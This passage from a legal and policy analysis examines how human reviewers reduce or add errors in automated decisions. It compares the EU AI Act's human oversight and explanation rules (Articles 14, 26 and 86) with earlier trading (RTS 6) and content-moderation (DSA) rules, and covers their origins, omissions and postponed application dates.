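The reviewer fails Gaube and colleagues' stricter test of whether oversight reduces harm. Her record would still look reassuring, because changing 25 decisions shows that she has real power and uses it.

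Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer catches more errors than she introduces. This happens when e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, d is the share of errors she catches, and f is the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. At her present values of d and f, e would have to be above about 3.8%, or at least 39 errors in 1,000 decisions. The table shows what would happen if something other than e changed.

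| Change | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The reviewer as described | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| She catches every error | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| She wrongly overturns only 0.2% of correct decisions | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| She sees only 100 decisions, which include 8 of the errors | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| A second person confirms 80% of her correct reversals and 10% of her mistaken ones | 4 | 2 | 8 |

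Training the reviewer to catch more errors isn't enough, because even if she caught every one, 20 decisions would still be wrong. She also has to overturn far fewer correct decisions, or review a group of cases in which errors are more common. Reviewing only 100 cases would also give her about four and a half minutes for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, instead of 27 seconds.

Complaints are one way to find decisions that are more likely to be wrong. If 300 of 1,000 contested decisions were wrong, a reviewer who corrected half of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reversed 2% of the right ones would fix 150 errors and create only 14 new ones. This is a good reason for the DSA to require human involvement after a complaint rather than at the first decision.

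Software can also choose which cases people review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system that ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they were getting, and showed moderators the highest-ranked ones first. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the engagement with hateful tweets in German. A similar result in Arabic required at least ten times as many, partly because the software did not detect hate speech equally well in both languages.

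Ranking can miss errors if the software makes the same mistakes as the first classifier. A classifier that is confidently wrong about quoted insults may never send them to a reviewer, so somebody also needs to check cases the software didn't select. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for US food benefits. When the software flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of the other cases raised the number to 25. Even when the software flagged every detectable error, ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number from 21 to 27. These results depend on assumed rates of human success, so they support checking unflagged cases but don't show how well real reviewers would do it.

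The reviewer in the example could also be worth having if the errors she fixes are, on average, more than four times as harmful as those she creates. A trading firm might accept delaying 20 sound orders for a few minutes to stop five that were a thousand times too large, but a platform shouldn't accept restoring 20 threats to recover five jokes that were removed by mistake.

A company needs to know both of her error rates to make this judgment, and it can't tell from a log of 25 reversals which five were right. A second reviewer could recheck all 25 without knowing the earlier decisions. Finding the errors she missed would be harder, because a random sample of 200 decisions she upheld would contain only about one error. The company could learn more by planting known errors among her cases, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff check.

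## What the EU AI Act's human oversight article shares with the earlier rules

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, names automation bias, which appears to be the first explicit mention of a cognitive bias in EU law, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The article shares much of the rest of its content with the earlier rules on trading and moderation: people who understand the software, a power to overrule it and a way to stop it. It is less clear whether lawmakers took these ideas from those rules or arrived at them another way.

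### What the overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, a use the Act classes as high-risk, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. The supplier must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must also deliver it in a way that enables the bank's overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

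- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

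To meet these requirements, the supplier might show the loan officer which facts lowered an applicant's score, warn that scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories, and include a button that sends an application for manual assessment. If the screen showed only "480: reject" and the officer couldn't approve the loan, the software would fail several of them.

Article 14 only requires the supplier to make oversight possible. It doesn't require anyone at the bank to overrule a score. Article 26 partly fills this gap with duties for the deployer, in this case the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities.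 Otherwise, the bank may organise its staff as it likes.

Together the two articles cover power and knowledge, two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, fairly well. On self-control they go little further than awareness of one bias, and they don't address whether the overseer has any reason to intervene. They also don't mention time. A loan officer who handles 200 applications in seven and a half hours has just over two minutes for each, however good the training. One could argue that "necessary support" includes a manageable workload, but a bank could just as easily argue that a help desk is enough.

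Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because the second person can catch the first person's mistakes. If the software produces 100 false matches and each person wrongly confirms 20, about 4 get past both people when their mistakes are independent, but all 20 do when the second person simply agrees with the first.

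This rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are among the most obvious users of the systems the rule covers, so the article's strictest form of human oversight may be missing where a mistaken match could lead to an arrest.

### The closest equivalents in trading and moderation

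Most of these requirements have a counterpart in the rules for trading or moderation, though the resemblance is closer for some than for others.

| AI Act | Closest earlier rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | RTS 6 duties on staff knowledge and live monitoring | RTS 6 specifies who must monitor and how fast alerts must arrive |
| Remain aware of automation bias | No binding equivalent | ESMA's advice on making warnings harder to dismiss came later, in 2026 |
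| Interpret the output | RTS 6 duty on compliance staff to understand algorithms in general | The AI Act also covers individual outputs |
| Disregard or reverse the output | DSA Article 20 | The DSA obliges the platform to reverse an unjustified decision |
| Stop the system | Kill functionality under RTS 6 | RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel its orders at every venue |
| Have two people verify a biometric match | RTS 6 procedure for releasing a blocked order | In trading, the two people have different roles |
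| Assign competent people with authority | RTS 6 staffing rules; "appropriately qualified staff" in the DSA | RTS 6 requires some monitors to be independent of the traders |

The most obvious similarity is between the AI Act's stop button and the kill switch in RTS 6, and using either leaves the problem of what to do next. A trading firm that cancels its orders still owns the shares it has bought, and a bank that stops its scoring software needs staff who can assess the waiting applicants by hand. The AI Act addresses this with the words "safe state", while RTS 6 has separate requirements for an orderly shutdown. Neither makes it easy to decide whether stopping is safer than continuing.

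The power to overrule the software under Article 14 of the AI Act resembles DSA Article 20, but the overseer decides whether to review a decision. Under Article 20, a user starts the review by complaining, and the platform must change its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. A loan applicant can't use Article 14 to demand that the loan officer reconsider a score, and an officer who accepts every score doesn't violate Article 14.

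The AI Act is clearer than the DSA about whether a person must be able to change individual decisions. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 20 of the DSA requires this or only requires someone to supervise the software. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the overseer be able to disregard the output in any particular situation, so checking samples and adjusting the model afterwards would not be enough. The loan officer therefore has the power to disregard the output in each case, but no duty to examine the case.

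The staffing rules differ most on independence. RTS 6 requires risk staff to watch the traders, because a trader may not want to stop a profitable algorithm. Under Article 26, the bank could assign oversight to a loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of applications processed. The officer would need authority and training, but nobody would have to check whether the bonus discourages them from using either.

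Azzutti (2024) finds in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* that the AI Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems are potentially superior to MiFID II's trading rules. But RTS 6 is more prescriptive than the AI Act about human oversight, since it specifies which staff are involved, requires particular limits and sets a deadline for alerts.

### Where Article 14 came from

*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the idea of human oversight through the policy papers that preceded the Act. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Commission didn't use the term "human oversight", but it already wanted people to be able to retrace how a system reached a decision. An expert group set up by the Commission gave a fuller account in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The group distinguished three degrees of human oversight and treated oversight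 as one safeguard among several. Intensive testing, for example, might make up for weak human supervision.

Article 14 partly keeps this approach. It requires oversight to aim at reducing risks, "in particular" when they persist despite the Act's other requirements. Trading rules similarly put testing and automatic limits first and rely on people to handle the problems these don't prevent.

The Commission adopted the group's guidelines in its White Paper of February 2020 and gave four examples of human oversight:

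1. A person reviews and approves the output before it takes effect.
2. The output takes effect at once, but a person can review and change it afterwards.
3. A person monitors the system while it runs and can intervene or switch it off.
4. The designers build in limits, and the system stops or hands over to a person when it reaches one.

Each form of oversight listed in the White Paper has a parallel in trading or moderation: a trader's approval of an order, a complaint about a removed post, live monitoring with a kill switch, and a hard block. The list resembles the earlier rules more closely than Article 14 does. But the White Paper's examples suggest that its drafters were thinking of other sectors. It illustrated the stop button and the built-in limits with driverless cars, and human review with applications for social security benefits and credit cards.

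The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act already mentioned automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* reports that the legislative history gives little insight into why. The best clue is an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgment. It cited experiments and called for training and "safety by design", but the final Act's preamble doesn't repeat this explanation. In 2022 the French and Czech governments, which each chaired the Council for half the year, proposed further amendments to the oversight rules. According to Griesel and Matschak, Parliament's version included most of them.

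Griesel and Matschak's account of the policy papers doesn't mention MiFID II, RTS 6 or the DSA, so it gives no evidence that the similarities come from borrowing. Borrowing is still possible. The Commission already knew about RTS 6, having adopted it in 2016. Its 2021 impact assessment or the negotiators' working papers could refer to the earlier rules, and officials can also borrow an idea without recording it.

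Lawmakers are particularly unlikely to have learned from how the DSA worked. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, only four months before the AI Act. The complaint rules began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023 and to other platforms in February 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Lawmakers could have copied the DSA's wording, but the Commission had no DSA reversal rates or transparency reports to learn from when it drafted the AI Act.

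The trading rules did have a record by 2021, when the Act was drafted. MiFID II had applied for more than three years, and Knight's accident had happened almost nine years earlier. The strongest European evidence for hard limits came later, from the Citigroup crash and ESMA's review of pre-trade controls. The drafters had none of that evidence, but the negotiators had some of it.

### Data protection and product safety

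Two other areas of EU law are more likely sources of the article. Griesel and Matschak write that the expert group explicitly followed Article 22 of the GDPR, which is a documented link at least for the principle that a person shouldn't be subject to a machine's decision alone.

Article 14 sets requirements for how a provider designs a system and doesn't mention the loan applicant. The GDPR doesn't explain this form, since its Article 22 gives a right to the person affected by a decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* attributes the focus on the provider to the EU's approach to product safety, in which the maker must show that a product is safe before selling it. Article 14's wording is consistent with this, since "intended purpose", "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and placing on the market are all product safety terms.

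The stop button also has a precedent in product law, since the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 already required most machines to have an emergency stop. A worker caught in a press and a loan officer whose software rejects every applicant both need a way to halt the system. A drafter familiar with factory equipment could have thought of the stop button without the example of a trading rule.

The 2026 amendments also support this explanation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts AI in machinery from direct application of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It instead requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These include human oversight, which evidently fits fairly easily into a list of safety requirements for machines.

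Product safety law fits automation bias less well. The bias occurs at the bank, when a tired loan officer accepts the software's score, but the supplier has the duty to enable awareness of it. The supplier can influence the bias through design, for instance by hiding the score until the officer has formed a view. It can't control how many applications the officer handles, or how a manager reacts when the officer overrides a rejection and the applicant fails to repay. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* calls this division of responsibility asymmetric and argues that future standards should hold both the supplier and the bank accountable.

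The human oversight article, then, most plausibly took its principle from data protection law and most of its form from product safety law. The trading and moderation rules look like separate answers to the same problem. Anyone who wants a person to control software will probably conclude that the person must be able to understand, overrule and stop it, so the similarities are weak evidence of borrowing.

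### What the AI Act left out

The most important omission is a mandatory hard limit. Article 14 makes the White Paper's fourth example optional. A supplier can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It could therefore leave the bank to carry out all the measures, provided this is enough for the level of risk.

This flexibility is defensible because the Act covers software that scores loans, marks exams and helps to run power grids. No single list of limits would suit them all, since a control such as a price collar has no use in marking exams.

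But RTS 6 leaves the numbers to each firm too, and the AI Act could have required each supplier to define the conditions in which its system must stop or hand the case to a person. Lending software trained on applicants aged 25 to 65 could be blocked from scoring a 19-year-old. If it normally rejects 20% of applicants and suddenly rejects 60%, it could pause until someone has investigated. The pause would work much like an execution throttle, and it wouldn't depend on a loan officer noticing an unusual number of rejections. Leaving such stops optional is a serious omission, because at Citigroup hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken order before any shares were sold, while the monitoring teams stopped none of it.

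Article 14 requires only that overseers can monitor the system to detect problems, and it doesn't require live alerts either. The Act could have required suppliers to choose an alert deadline that suited the harm. The five-second deadline in RTS 6 would be pointless for most loan decisions, which can wait until the next day. But without any deadline, a bank might discover a fault in its quarterly figures, after thousands of rejections.

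The third omission is a right to have a person review a complaint. Articles 14 and 26 give a rejected loan applicant no equivalent of the DSA's internal complaint process, although being refused a mortgage usually matters more than having a comment removed. The applicant may have a right to human intervention under the GDPR, but mainly if the decision was solely automated or, following the SCHUFA ruling, if the bank relied heavily on the credit score.

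### A right to an explanation instead

The AI Act does give people affected by high-risk systems a right. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure.

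In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European consumer organisation, says it successfully called for the Act to include the right to explanation. It argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, published a contribution saying that the right entered the Act with little discussion.

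An explanation is useful mainly if somebody has to respond to it. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that the software lowered her score because of a missed payment in 2023. If she can show that someone with a similar name missed the payment, she has a good argument, but Article 86 doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider. She would have to rely on the bank's goodwill, data protection law or a court. The DSA would oblige a platform to restore a removed comment if the user made an equally good argument.

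Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect. It applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" the software's output, so a bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign every rejection, and the applicant doesn't have to prove that the officer's role was only formal. It is also narrower, since it covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to AlgoSoc's contribution, the equivalent right in the GDPR is therefore likely to limit Article 86's practical effect.

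The DSA requires a platform to send a statement of reasons for most restrictions, including minor ones, without being asked, whereas Article 86 gives the person a right to request an explanation. The platform's statement may still be too general to help, as TikTok's was.

### Neither trading nor moderation is on the list

The two sectors with the longest experience of these controls fall outside Article 14, at least for now. ESMA points out that trading firms may still have a lighter duty under the Act. If a trading system meets the Act's definition of AI and deals directly with people, for example through a chat window, the firm may have to tell them they are dealing with AI. A trading algorithm that only sends orders to an exchange would not trigger that duty.

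Content moderation isn't among the eight high-risk areas in Annex III either. Those areas include education, employment, law enforcement, and justice and democratic processes, and the 2026 amendments didn't change the annex. A platform could still run a high-risk system, because the list includes systems intended to influence how people vote. But a classifier that removes hate speech has a different purpose, even if its mistakes affect an election debate.

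The amendments also settle which law comes first for AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council describe the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits as the "first point of entry" for assessing these systems. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. This avoids assessing the same software twice, but it means moderation will continue to depend mainly on the DSA and its unresolved wording about supervision.

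If lawmakers added trading to the high-risk list, financial firms would still get some relief from the Act's duties. Under Article 26, a financial institution meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. It can also keep the system's logs with its other regulatory records. Banks that use loan-scoring software, which is already on the list, can expect the same relief once the duties apply.

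The relief covers only monitoring. It doesn't remove the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers with authority and support, or the provider's duties under Article 14. Many trading firms write their own algorithms, so they would be both provider and deployer and would have to meet both sets of requirements. A firm that complies with RTS 6 already has limits and a kill switch, so its new work would probably be to address automation bias and make individual outputs easier to interpret.

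### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. As of October 2026, no supplier or deployer has to comply with either article, so there is no enforcement record to compare with Knight's or Citigroup's.

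The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay partly to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations in May 2023 to write standards for the Act. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without such standards, a supplier must interpret "effectively overseen" itself, and a regulator in another country may disagree.

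The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product legislation, but only say that support for the high-risk rules in general should be ready "in due time". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* proposes that the standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. The standards could also require suppliers to test oversight before a sale, for instance by planting wrong scores among correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones a typical loan officer catches.

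Staff training has a weaker legal basis in the meantime. The Act's general rule on AI literacy, which already applies, now requires companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Lawmakers added that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't seem to apply to it. Sozialministerium (2025), a guide from Austria's social affairs ministry written before the amendments, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. A rejected applicant may therefore already have a right to an explanation. But the deployer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved is in Article 26, which doesn't apply until December 2027, so she may not know to ask for one.

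Deployers could also argue that the right has little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. If the bank's software went on sale in 2025 and its design stays the same, the supplier may never have to add a stop button or explain its scores. Further copies of the same model can be sold after the deadline on the same terms.

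This exemption gives suppliers a reason to leave old systems unchanged, but old software can be unsafe, as Knight's was when the firm reactivated a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.
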